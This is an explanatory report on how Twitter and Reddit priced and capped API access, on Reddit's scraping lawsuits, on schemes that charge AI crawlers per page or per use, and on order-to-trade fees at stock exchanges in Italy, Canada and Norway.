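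Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, said the company had to charge to end automated spam. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the change also hindered accounts that post automatic updates about natural disasters and extreme weather. A charge may well drive out those accounts before it drives out spammers, because a volunteer who runs a storm-warning account earns nothing from it. Spammers earn something from each message and can pay, or they can post through the website instead.

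One of Twitter's higher tiers cost $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, which Michigan Public (2023) described as too much for most developers and academics. Developers also quoted a price of $42,000 for 50 million tweets, or 84 cents per thousand.

### The caps on reading

By the end of June 2023, Twitter had also stopped showing posts to people who weren't logged in, so it could count reading by account instead of by IP address. On 1 July, Musk announced daily caps on the number of posts an account could read, and raised them twice the same day.

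| Type of account | First cap | Second cap | Third cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (paying subscribers) | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Unverified | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| New and unverified | 300 | 400 | 500 |

An unverified user who scrolled past a post every three seconds would have reached the first cap in half an hour and the third in 50 minutes. Hootsuite (2023) warned that people who had just opened an account because of the login rule would soon see the message "rate limit exceeded".

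The caps did less to restrict a scraper who could buy accounts. To copy ten million posts a day under the third set, a scraper would have needed 20,000 new accounts. At the 2025 price of ten cents per phone verification for X, those accounts would cost $2,000. That would add 20 cents to the cost of every thousand posts if Twitter banned each account after a single day, or two cents if the accounts lasted ten days. Both figures are well below the 84 cents that Twitter charged for a thousand tweets through its API, although a scraper would also have to pay for failed verifications and for proxies to disguise the traffic. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Imposes Twitter Read Caps As Rate Limit Exceeded Warning Persists* suggested that Twitter gave new accounts the lowest cap to discourage scrapers from opening them, but the lower cap would only have doubled the number of accounts a scraper needed.

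Musk said the caps were a response to "extreme levels of data scraping & system manipulation" (Silicon Republic, 2023). His post included no traffic figures, and other explanations fit the same facts. Subscribers could read ten times as many posts as established accounts that didn't pay, so the caps also gave people a reason to subscribe. Twitter might also have capped reading because it was short of server capacity for some other reason. But Twitter loses a chance to show an advertisement whenever a user can't open a post, so it had good reason to avoid such low caps unless it thought it had a serious problem of some kind. Musk called the caps temporary but gave no end date.

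### Reddit's price and the Apollo bill

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for heavy use of its API. TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained* quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as writing that "we can no longer subsidize commercial entities that require large-scale data use". From 1 July, Reddit charged 24 cents per 1,000 calls. An app could still make 100 calls a minute free if it identified itself through OAuth, a standard login system for apps, and ten a minute if it did not. Huffman said 90% of apps fell within these limits, while figures Reddit published in mid-June put the share at 98%.

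The best-known app outside the limits was Apollo, a program for reading Reddit on an iPhone. Its developer, Christian Selig, learned of the price on a call with Reddit at the end of May. MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Would Need to Pay $20 Million Per Year* (2023) gives his figures: $12,000 for 50 million requests, and seven billion requests in the previous month. The bill follows directly:

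7 billion ÷ 50 million = 140

140 × $12,000 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year.

The average Apollo user made 344 requests a day, or 10,320 over 30 days. Those requests would have cost $2.48, more than twice what Apollo charged its subscribers. Huffman disputed the estimate of $20 million. Selig's multiplication is correct, so the real bill would have depended on how far Apollo could reduce its requests. With a subscription of $1.25 a month, the app would have had to halve them to cover Reddit's charge, even if every user subscribed.

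Apollo exceeded the free limit of 100 calls a minute because Reddit counted calls per app rather than per person. Apollo made seven billion requests a month, which is about 162,000 a minute, or 1,600 times the limit, but its average user made only one request every four minutes. If Reddit had given each user an allowance of 100 calls a minute, much as GitHub gives each user an hourly allowance, Apollo might have owed nothing. Counting per app also means that a scraper who can register several apps gains another 144,000 free calls a day with each one.

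Selig also objected that the price had little to do with what the calls cost Reddit. Tsai (2023), in *Reddit to Charge for API*, quotes his comparison with Imgur, an image-hosting site that charged him $166 for 50 million calls, about a seventieth of Reddit's price. Reddit may have been counting the advertising revenue it could lose when people used other apps instead of its own. Selig treated the $20 million as this opportunity cost in a later call and proposed, "mostly" as a joke, that Reddit pay him $10 million to shut Apollo down. If Reddit really lost $20 million a year to the app, it would have recovered the payment in six months.

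A price per call also burdens reading apps more than AI companies. An app repeatedly fetches the same popular discussions for different users, while a company training a model needs to copy each discussion only once. A billion calls cost $240,000 at Reddit's rate, which is a small expense for a large AI developer but prohibitive for an app that earns about a dollar a month from each subscriber.

### The protest and the exemptions

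On 12 June 2023, thousands of Reddit's forums, called subreddits, closed to visitors in protest. Fortune (2023) counted nearly 9,000 that took part, and more than 4,000 were still closed that Friday. The volunteer moderators were especially angry because many of them did that work through apps such as Apollo.

Reddit kept the price but made exceptions. It promised that access would stay free for moderators' tools and bots, and according to Fortune (2023) it exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities. Apollo and another popular app, Reddit Is Fun, qualified for neither exception and shut down. *Reddit API Pricing 2026* (Bundzylo, 2026) found no change in the price since 2023.

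Some users may have left Reddit once the apps closed, but the site still had 130 million daily users in August 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Many observers had expected users to leave in large numbers (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025, *Reddit Rehab*).

### Revenue from licences

Reddit has earned far more from licensing its data to AI companies than it would have from Apollo's bill. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, values the Google agreement at $60 million. Tech for Dev, a developers' site, puts the income from both at about $130 million in 2024, though it is a weaker source than a company filing.

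According to Clubic's *Reddit ferme le robinet du RSS*, Reddit earned $43 million from sources other than advertising in the second quarter of 2026, up 24% on a year earlier. Licences make up only part of that, so the figure is an upper limit on licence revenue. At 24 cents per thousand, $43 million would pay for about 179 billion API calls in three months, more than eight times as many as Apollo used to make.

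It's harder to say how much of this money Reddit owes to the 2023 decision. AI companies had less reason to buy a licence while they could download the same discussions free through the API, so ending free access probably strengthened Reddit's position. But demand for training data also grew quickly in those years, and the threat of a lawsuit gave buyers another reason to pay. The list price probably wasn't the main attraction for Reddit, since a company that copied every post once at 24 cents per thousand calls might have owed much less than $60 million.

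### Did scraping fall?

Neither company has published a count of scraping before and after its changes. Such a count would be difficult because scrapers disguise themselves as ordinary visitors. An increase in scraping wouldn't prove that the limits had failed, because demand for data rose so much after 2023 that scraping might have grown faster without them.

The best available evidence is what Reddit did next, as it went on to restrict one route after another.

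| Date | Route | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | API, above the free limits | 24 cents per 1,000 calls |
| July 2024 | Crawling by search engines | A new robots.txt file barred crawlers other than Google's |
| May 2026 | Pages in the data format JSON, without a login | Closed |
| November 2026 | RSS feeds | Closure set for 13 November |
| March 2027 | Remaining public access to the API | Closure planned |

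Each of the routes closed in 2026 was a free alternative to the paid API. Anyone could add ".json" to the address of a Reddit page and get its contents in a form that programs read easily. RSS feeds let a program fetch a forum's newest posts without logging in. Reddit called RSS "a common surface for large-scale scraping and automated abuse" in its notice of 30 September 2026, quoted in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). So Reddit considered scraping a serious problem three years after it began charging. The price may have reduced scraping through the API while moving much of it to free routes.

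Scrapers could also read Reddit's ordinary web pages through residential proxies, which cost about 15 cents per thousand pages in 2026, compared with 24 cents per thousand API calls. The comparison is rough because a call and a page may contain different amounts of text, but the API was evidently no cheaper than scraping.

### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has sued companies that it says took its data without permission. It sued Anthropic in San Francisco on 4 June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped Reddit to train Claude in breach of the site's user agreement. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) mentions an alleged 100,000 visits by bots. If each visit fetched one page, the same number of API calls would have cost $24. Reddit's complaint is therefore about getting Anthropic to pay for permission to use the posts commercially, and has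 little to do with unpaid API fees.

Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that Reddit was really making copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear. According to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026), the judge disagreed and sent the case back to the state court in March 2026 because Reddit was relying on its user agreement and technical safeguards, which give it rights beyond those in copyright law. In September a San Francisco judge largely refused to dismiss the suit. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) reports that the judge accepted as sufficient Reddit's allegation that Anthropic had kept scraping after Reddit told it to stop. Reddit needs to rewrite two of its five claims, unjust enrichment and trespass. No court has yet decided whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges.

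In October 2025 Reddit filed another suit, against the scraping companies SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy and the AI search company Perplexity. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that the scrapers could not get past its own barriers, so they disguised their programs as people and collected its posts from Google's search results. SerpApi sells search results to other companies, with one product starting at $75 a month, according to *Fakery, free-riding and the fight for SERP data*.

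The case depends on SearchGuard, a system that Google introduced in January 2025 to keep programs out of its search results. Reddit argues that the scrapers broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that forbids bypassing technical protection for copyrighted works. On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the main claims under this law to proceed. He dismissed one of the claims about trafficking in circumvention tools and the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. In December another defendant, Oxylabs, largely failed to get out of the suit. Oxylabs argued that its service also has legitimate uses and that it is based in Lithuania, but the judge accepted neither as a reason to release it, Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*.

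Another judge had dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi earlier that summer. According to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*, Google had claimed only in general terms to hold licences for the material in its results, while Reddit pointed to an agreement that expressly forbids certain uses. A written licence may therefore help a platform in court as well as bring in money.

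### Protecting the posts or charging a toll

Reddit's best argument is that it pays to run the site while other companies profit from taking its contents in bulk. It kept access free for small apps in 2023, offered licences to large users, and sued companies that it says ignored its rules and barriers. Engelmayer found that the harm Reddit describes is the kind the anti-circumvention law was meant to prevent. That finding only lets the case continue, but it counts against the view that Reddit has no legitimate interest in posts it didn't write.

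SerpApi replies that Reddit is charging for other people's work. Under Reddit's user agreement, users keep ownership of their posts and give the company a non-exclusive licence. SerpApi (2026) argues that Reddit therefore has no copyright to protect, and that SerpApi never visited Reddit, only Google's public results. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) objects more broadly that companies are charging for access to a web that used to be open.

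In August 2026 SerpApi also filed antitrust claims against Reddit. Its best evidence is that since July 2024 Reddit has served Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and served everyone else one that forbids it. Three days after the change, a consultancy called Merj requested the file with one of Google's own tools and received the permissive version. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had stopped crawling Reddit, and SerpApi says that DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access too. For the first six months, SearchGuard did not yet exist to protect the posts that appeared in Google's results, which SerpApi takes as a sign that Reddit's motive was commercial.

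The two accounts are largely compatible. A company can suffer from scraping and also want to sell what the scrapers take, and the same restriction serves both purposes. But the accounts lead to different predictions about who keeps access. A company concerned only with server load would have no obvious reason to turn away a small search engine that crawled slowly, yet Reddit's new file barred such crawlers too. Some websites now try to offer access to any crawler at a set price instead of negotiating with a few large buyers.

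### What developers, moderators and researchers lost

Developers of large reading apps lost their access almost at once, while for smaller developers and moderators the change came in stages. In 2023 Reddit assured them that their tools would stay free, and in August 2026 it still promised to "continue to support limited public API access". But under the September notice, Reddit will start removing access on 12 January 2027 for apps whose developers haven't registered or answered its messages, and will close the public API to the rest in March. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October, according to Rijo.

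Moderators' bots can move to Devvit, Reddit's own platform for apps, and Reddit has started a $1 million programme to help developers move them. Devvit bots run on Reddit's machines and under its terms, so the company can see and limit what each one does without having to work out who is behind an API key. However, volunteers have to rewrite tools that already work. According to Reddit's notice, there is no replacement for people who only used RSS to follow a forum.

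Researchers had used Twitter's data to study subjects such as health and politics, and Twitter had given academics special access. Engadget (2023) noted that the February announcement didn't specify whether that access would continue. Poynter (2023) found nearly unanimous dismay among the researchers, developers and journalists who relied on the API. It spoke to Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation that had used the API for free and couldn't find out what it would have to pay.

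These reports show that prices rose beyond many academic budgets and that researchers expected to lose access. They don't include a count of the projects that ended, shrank or never started. A count of published papers would understate the loss for some time, because researchers can keep analysing data they collected before 2023. Studies of current events, such as how a rumour spreads during an election, would be affected first because they can't use old data. A $5,000-a-month plan would cost $15,000 for a three-month campaign.

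## Can websites charge AI crawlers instead of blocking them?

Reddit negotiated a licence with an AI company, but most websites are too small to do this. They can instead post a price per page, and any crawler whose operator accepts the price can fetch the page. As with any price per action, the operator can't reduce the bill by using more accounts or IP addresses.

### How a charge per page works

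In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private test of a system called pay per crawl. It relies on HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which websites had hardly used before. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) sets out the exchange:

1. The crawler requests a page and signs the request, so that Cloudflare can check who operates it.
2. If the site charges this crawler, Cloudflare returns code 402 and the price instead of the page.
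3. The crawler either leaves or repeats the request with a header that accepts the price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page with code 200 and a header that confirms the charge.

A crawler can skip a step by stating in its first request the most it will pay. If the site's price is no higher than that, the crawler gets the page and pays the site's price.

Cloudflare adds up the charges, then bills the crawler's operator and pays the site, so no money moves during the exchange. Separate card payments would be impractical for such small sums. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard American rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent payment would be just over 30 cents.

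A crawler whose operator has no billing account with Cloudflare also gets code 402 but can't pay, so the charge effectively blocks it. The site's robots.txt file is always free, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025). If requests for that file returned code 402, a crawler could ignore the file's rules, just as it can when they return code 429.

### Other payment systems

x402 is an open payment protocol from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, the client requests a resource, receives code 402 with the payment terms, and repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A company called a facilitator verifies the payment and records it on a blockchain, a public ledger. The money is usually USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. The buyer needs a funded wallet but no account with the seller, which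 suits an agent that has never visited the site before.

The start-up TollBit redirects AI bots from a publisher's pages to a paywall. AI companies register with TollBit and pay the rates each publisher sets.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that publishers can use to state their terms for crawling and using their content. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* describes it as an extension of robots.txt, which can only permit or forbid crawling. With RSL, a publisher can ask for credit, a payment per crawl, or a payment per inference (each time a model uses the content to produce an answer). RSL doesn't collect the money, and a crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore RSL too.

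| System | Who sets the price | Who identifies the crawler | Who settles the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per crawl | The website | Cloudflare, from the signature | Cloudflare |
| x402 | The seller | Nobody, since a wallet is enough to pay | A facilitator |
| TollBit | The website | TollBit, once the operator registers | TollBit |
| RSL | The publisher | The website or a service it uses | A payment service that the publisher names |

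### How much crawlers and agents pay

Outsiders can measure x402 because its payments are on public blockchains. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They then traced which wallets had funded which others and where the money went afterwards.

The researchers classed 21% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet had paid itself or the money had circulated within a closed group. Another 64% were between linked wallets. Some of these may be genuine, since a company that manages wallets for many customers would leave the same pattern. The fictitious payments made up 54% of the value, which leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine trade. The researchers could trace only $187,861 of that, or about $670 a day, to a service they could name.

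Fake payments are cheap because the facilitators cover the blockchain's fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000. A catalogue listed 25,163 resources for sale on Base, but they belonged to just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Many of these sellers offered data or software services instead of web pages, so the income from crawlers was probably even smaller.

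The study ended just before Cloudflare opened a waiting list for its Monetization Gateway, which lets a site charge for pages or other resources through x402. In *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, Lohe (2026) suggested prices such as a few cents for a web search. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* that the gateway was in closed beta by 1 October.

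Pay per crawl was still in closed beta in August 2026, more than a year after its launch, according to Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals*.

There is more evidence from TollBit, though the figures are its own. Its chief executive told Digiday, for *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*, that nearly 20% of almost 7,000 sites had earned something, from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands a month. TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* says that the company detected over 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026 and sent more than 2.6 billion bots to its paywall. Bots may leave without paying, so the paywall figure is a poor guide to income. Press Gazette quotes a forecast that AI visitors will become publishers' main source of revenue, along with an admission that this year's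 income is "not going to make their year".

The RSL Collective (2025) claimed the support of more than 1,500 organisations when it published version 1.0 of RSL in December 2025. Most of those it named, such as the Associated Press and The Guardian, are publishers who would receive the payments, so their support is weak evidence that AI companies will pay.

### What one cent a page does

Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a guide for crawler operators, uses a charge of one cent in an example. At that price, a crawl of ten million pages costs

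10,000,000 × $0.01 = $100,000,

while an agent that reads 20 pages to answer one question pays

20 × $0.01 = $0.20.

Suppose a small company expects to earn $20,000 from copying the ten million pages. Each page is worth 0.2 cents to it, so a price of one cent a page stops the crawl. The agent's user would pay 50 cents for a good answer, or 2.5 cents a page, so the agent keeps reading.

The same price has the reverse effect with different buyers. A large AI developer that values the archive at $1 million will pay $100,000 for it. A free chatbot that earns one cent in advertising per answer can't spend 20 cents per answer on pages. The price stops whichever use is worth less per page, even if the other use takes far more pages.

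The developer pays once and can train several models on its copy, but the agents' operator pays again for every question. After 500,000 questions, the operator has also paid $100,000, the price of the whole archive. An operator that expects more questions than that would spend less by buying every page once and answering from its own copy, unless the site's terms forbid it.

A site could avoid some of this by charging different prices for training and for agents. It would then need to know each crawler's purpose, and the operator would have a reason to declare whichever purpose is cheaper. According to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026), sites may charge agents less when they explain their visits. Sites have little way to check these explanations.

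Nobody yet knows how much buyers would pay. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) tested pricing methods on traffic from HardwareLuxx, a technology site, but had to assume what buyers would pay because that site, like most others, had no sales data. It valued each article at 0.4 cents per crawler visit, which made the median article worth two cents. But visits may be a poor guide to value. Based on Cloudflare's data, Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* attributes more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots to fetching pages that haven't changed.

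### Charging per use

One reason Cloudflare is moving away from charging per crawl, according to Conroy, is that a crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it many times and never use it. In July 2026 Cloudflare began changing pay per crawl into "pay per use". One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its results. Another, You.com, lets agents buy single pieces of premium content.

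Charging per use ties payment more closely to a page's value than charging per crawl does, but it makes the count harder to check. A site can see crawls in its own logs, but it relies on AI companies to report uses. A company that under-reports them pays less.

Charging per use also removes the penalty for wasteful crawling. At one cent per page crawled, refetching ten million unchanged pages costs $100,000, so an operator has good reason to check for changes first. Under per-use charging, refetching them is free. Cloudflare is separately trying to cut this waste by telling crawlers when pages change, and its chief executive says OpenAI pays for these hints.

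### Crawlers that don't identify themselves

All these charges depend on blocking crawlers that don't pay. At a cent a page, a company would pay $100,000 for ten million pages, but it could disguise its crawler and request them through residential proxies for about $1,500 at the median price. A site that can't block disguised crawlers therefore can't charge much more than the cost of scraping, except to companies that worry about lawsuits or their reputation.

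x402 doesn't solve this, although it needs no signed identity. A site that wants people to read free still has to tell them apart from programs, and an agent that passes for a person doesn't have to pay.

Jonathan Roberts, chief innovation officer at the publisher People Inc, described the tactics of the most aggressive crawler operators in a TollBit report quoted by Press Gazette. They begin with a named crawler, then send an anonymous one, then one that poses as Google's, then one that scrolls the page like a human reader. People Inc blocks each of these. Finally, the operators use household connections and mobile devices. Roberts said of this stage, "We are able to block some of this activity, but not all."

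Cloudflare's strategy chief, Stephanie Cohen, told Press Gazette that the company's blocks very rarely fail. TollBit's report calls bots "shockingly effective" at evading protections. Both companies sell blocking tools, so Cloudflare has a reason to overstate how well its product works, and TollBit has a reason to overstate the need for one. Research on residential proxies fits Roberts's account better.

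Scraping grew by 29% in the third quarter of 2025 and by 20% in the fourth, or about 55% over the half-year, according to TollBit data reported by Digiday. It might have grown faster without the paywalls.

Blocking can still bring in money if it stops the richest AI companies. People Inc's chief executive, Neil Vogel, told investors that AI companies were "really coming to the table" because his company blocked almost all of them. He was describing licensing, not payment by the page. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and credit them to the scarcity that blocking creates. But their count begins more than two years before Cloudflare started blocking AI crawlers by default, so other causes must explain some of the deals.

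A paid route can also attract buyers by being better than scraping. TollBit offers pages as clean text, which costs less to process with a model than a full web page. When a user is waiting, spending a few cents may be better for an agent than retrying through several proxies.

### Archives, researchers and small developers

Creative Commons (2025), the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences, warns that charging crawlers could shut out researchers, non-profits, educators and institutions that preserve cultural heritage. A university that wants to study ten million pages would owe the same $100,000 as an AI company, but would have no product to earn the money back.

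Cloudflare lets site owners admit chosen crawlers for free or leave some pages uncharged, and owners who use RSL can ask for attribution instead of money. Creative Commons (2025) has worked with RSL to give publishers such choices. But an archive that copies pages from a million sites can't ask a million owners for an exemption, so its access depends largely on the default settings owners are given.

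Posted prices may help small developers with small purchases but put them at a disadvantage on large ones. At one cent a page, a start-up can buy 5,000 pages for $50 without hiring a lawyer, whereas a licence like Reddit's costs far more than it can afford. But a billion pages to train its own model would cost $10 million, which a large competitor can afford much more easily.

### The intermediary's power

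Charging crawlers requires someone to keep the accounts, and at present that is often Cloudflare. The company says more than 20% of the web and nearly 80% of leading AI companies use its services. It checks crawlers' signatures, sorts crawlers into categories, bills their operators and recommends settings to website owners. In September 2026 it began recommending that new sites block agents on pages with advertising. Such a change can affect many sites whose owners never considered whether to block agents.

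Small publishers benefit from a single intermediary because one account replaces thousands of contracts. They could also use open standards such as x402, which no single company owns, but three facilitators handle most of x402's volume, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). Pay per crawl works only for sites behind Cloudflare's network, whereas *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a system that would let any website state and enforce its own terms.

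### Google's shared crawler

Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site that blocks it to demand payment also disappears from search results. Few owners will risk that, because Google provides about 88% of referral traffic (visits through links from other sites), according to Weiss and colleagues. Cloudflare reports that fewer than 1% of sites block search crawlers, while 17% restrict AI training. People Inc blocks almost all other crawlers that don't have a deal, but not Google's.

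Cloudflare planned to block such mixed-use crawlers by default on pages with advertising, starting on 15 September 2026. That day, it instead introduced a milder setting, described in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, which lets sites refuse AI training while Google, Apple and Microsoft continue to crawl them for search. In return, the three companies must let sites opt out of training and of AI summaries, show owners which pages they made available for training, and confirm that opting out of training won't affect ordinary search results. Cloudflare accepted promises with deadlines for requirements the companies couldn't yet meet.

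Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google in June to let publishers opt out of its AI search features. Mann (2026), in *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out*, reports that Google has nine months to comply in full. Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* notes that the main method before the order, a tag called nosnippet, also removed the preview text from ordinary search results.

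Google says its new control won't affect a site's ordinary ranking, according to Thubron's *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search*. A publisher that uses it will lose the visitors who come from Google's AI features, and the order doesn't require Google to pay publishers that stay in. The authority expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, which helps a national newspaper more than a site too small for Google to negotiate with.

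## What happened when stock exchanges limited trading algorithms?

Stock exchanges have limited automated traders for more than a decade, and they can measure the results much better than a website can. Only licensed members can send orders, for themselves or for clients. The exchange records every message, so researchers can compare trading before and after a new limit.

Most of these limits concern orders that never lead to a trade. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price. It waits in the exchange's order book until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. High-frequency trading firms run programs that place, change and cancel such orders within a fraction of a second. Regulators suspect that some of this activity is manipulation, such as flooding an exchange with orders to slow down competitors.

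But many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same share and earn the spread, the gap between the two prices. When news moves the price, a market maker has to change both orders before somebody accepts the old ones, so honest market making also produces many messages per trade. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite a study of Nordic data in which market makers sent over 80% of all high-frequency orders.

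### Fees, caps, delays and checks

An order-to-trade fee charges members whose orders greatly outnumber their trades. Suppose an exchange allows 70 orders per trade, and a member sends 1 million orders in a month but makes only 10,000 trades. The allowance is 700,000 orders, so the member pays for the other 300,000. At the Oslo Stock Exchange's price of 0.05 kroner per order, the bill would be 15,000 kroner, or about $2,600 at the time.

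Exchanges can also cap the messages that each member sends per second, which is an ordinary rate limit. The European Union has required trading venues to have such caps since 2018. A cap protects the exchange's computers, but unless it exempts cancellations, it can stop a market maker from withdrawing an outdated price.

The American exchange IEX uses a speed bump, a deliberate delay that holds up each incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending it through a long coil of fibre-optic cable. IEX uses that time to update orders that follow the market price, before a faster trader can trade against them at the old price. The delay doesn't limit how many orders a firm can send per second. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a speed bump that mainly delayed orders that trade immediately, which gave market makers time to change their prices before those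 orders arrived.

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The rule ended "naked access", in which clients used a broker's connection without any checks by the broker. The broker's systems must reject an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an obviously wrong price or size, or seems to duplicate an earlier one.

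Unlike a message fee, these checks limit the money at risk. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million for breaking the rule. An order-to-trade fee would hardly have applied, because so many of the orders led to trades.

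### Three charges introduced in 2012

The best evidence on message fees comes from Italy, Canada and Norway, which each introduced one in 2012. Italy's market regulator, CONSOB, wanted to curb high-frequency trading because it feared manipulation and overloaded systems. The Canadian regulator, IIROC, used its fee to recover its own costs and said the new charges better reflected what drove those costs (Flanagan 2012, *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*). In Norway, the Oslo exchange itself set the fee to discourage orders it considered useless to other traders.

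| | Italy | Canada | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 2012 | 2 April | 1 April | 1 September |
| What costs money | Orders above 100 per trade, counted daily | Every message and every trade | Messages above 70 per trade, counted monthly |
| Price | 1 to 2.5 euro cents, up to €1,000 a day per firm | About 0.022 cents a message and 5.5 cents a trade | 0.05 kroner |
| Main exemptions | None | Some for registered market makers | Orders left unchanged for over a second, and changes that improve an order's price or size |

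### Did traders send fewer messages?

Canada's charge was tiny, but message traffic fell sharply. In *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) used Toronto Stock Exchange records that identified the trader behind each message. They classed 94 of 3,516 trader identities as message-intensive, and those 94 sent 82% of all messages. Total traffic in the 248 stocks they studied fell from 20 million messages a day in March to 14.6 million in April.

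The average message-intensive trader sent 250,000 messages a day, which would cost $55 at the new rate. It also made about 5,000 trades a day, and the charge for those trades rose from roughly $110 to $275. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the higher charge per trade.

Traders may have reacted so strongly because nobody knew April's price in advance. IIROC divided its costs among traders according to their share of all messages and trades, so if a few heavy users stopped trading, the rest would have to pay much more.

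Italy's fee was also small for a large firm. A firm paid one cent for each excess order until it reached the daily cap at 100,000, and any more that day were free. Friederich and Payne cite a CONSOB study in which only seven of about 90 member firms had average ratios above 100 before the fee, and the highest was 1,947. Afterwards the average daily ratio fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and the fee raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms worried less about the fee than about what CONSOB might do next if they ignored it.

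The evidence that Oslo's fee reduced traffic is weaker. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) reports that the average stock had 24.4 messages per trade in autumn 2011 and 16.7 in autumn 2012. But the figure had already fallen to 17.3 between January and May 2012, and the exchange didn't announce the fee until 25 May.

Jørgensen and colleagues also found 64 cases in May of a member sending more than 50 messages per trade in a particular stock. By September the ratio in those cases had fallen by 36% on average, while in the other 2,311 cases it had risen by 54%. Unusually high ratios tend to fall and low ones to rise even without a fee, so this comparison probably overstates the fee's effect. The exchange told the researchers that no trader had ever paid the fee.

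### What happened to trading costs?

Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from five other eurozone countries in the two months before and the two months after the fee began. Spreads didn't change relative to the comparison group, although Jørgensen and colleagues say the study found a 15% rise. However, depth, the total value of the waiting orders, fell by about 20% at the best prices and by 30% across the five best price levels. For the larger companies, depth at the best prices fell by around 40%.

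When order books are thinner, each trade moves the price further. Over ten trades, the price moved about 45% more than before. An investor who buys a large holding in small pieces therefore pays more for the later pieces, even if the first costs the same. The change also counts against the view that high-frequency orders vanish when anybody tries to trade. If that were true of the missing orders, losing them should not have made trading more expensive.

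Milan's share of trading in the Italian stocks fell from 81.7% to 78.7%, so some orders may have moved to rival exchanges that charged no fee. But depth also fell when Friederich and Payne added all the exchanges together, which means the rivals hadn't replaced the depth Milan lost.

In Canada, spreads widened by 9%. Institutions (traders who build large positions) paid wider spreads when they traded immediately, but their overall returns didn't change. Retail traders (private individuals) saw no significant change in the spreads they paid. However, they did nearly half of their trading through limit orders, and after the change, prices moved further against them once somebody accepted those orders. Measured at the day's closing price, their average loss rose from 3.9 to 6.4 hundredths of a percent, or from $3.90 to $6.40 on $10,000 of trades. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, a 2016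 version of the study found that retail traders' costs rose as well.

The Canadian study compares March with April and has no control market, so another change in April could explain part of the result. Malinova and colleagues did adjust for swings in the American market. They cite a later study of Chi-X, a smaller Canadian exchange, that covered 19 months and also found wider spreads.

Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant harm in Oslo when they compared stocks with many messages per trade, where the fee was more likely to matter, with stocks that had few. They also found no sign that trading had moved to rival exchanges. But their estimates were imprecise. They estimated that spreads rose by 0.014 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.21. The average spread was about 2.8%, so the study could easily have missed a 9% rise like Canada's, which would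 be about 0.25 points.

### Why the results differ

Jørgensen and colleagues think Oslo avoided harm because its exemptions protect market makers. When a share's price rises and a market maker raises both its buy and sell orders, only the new sell order counts towards the ratio. The new buy order is exempt because it offers other traders a better price. In a quiet market, both orders stay in place for more than a second, so neither counts. If a trader posts orders and withdraws them at once, nearly all of them count.

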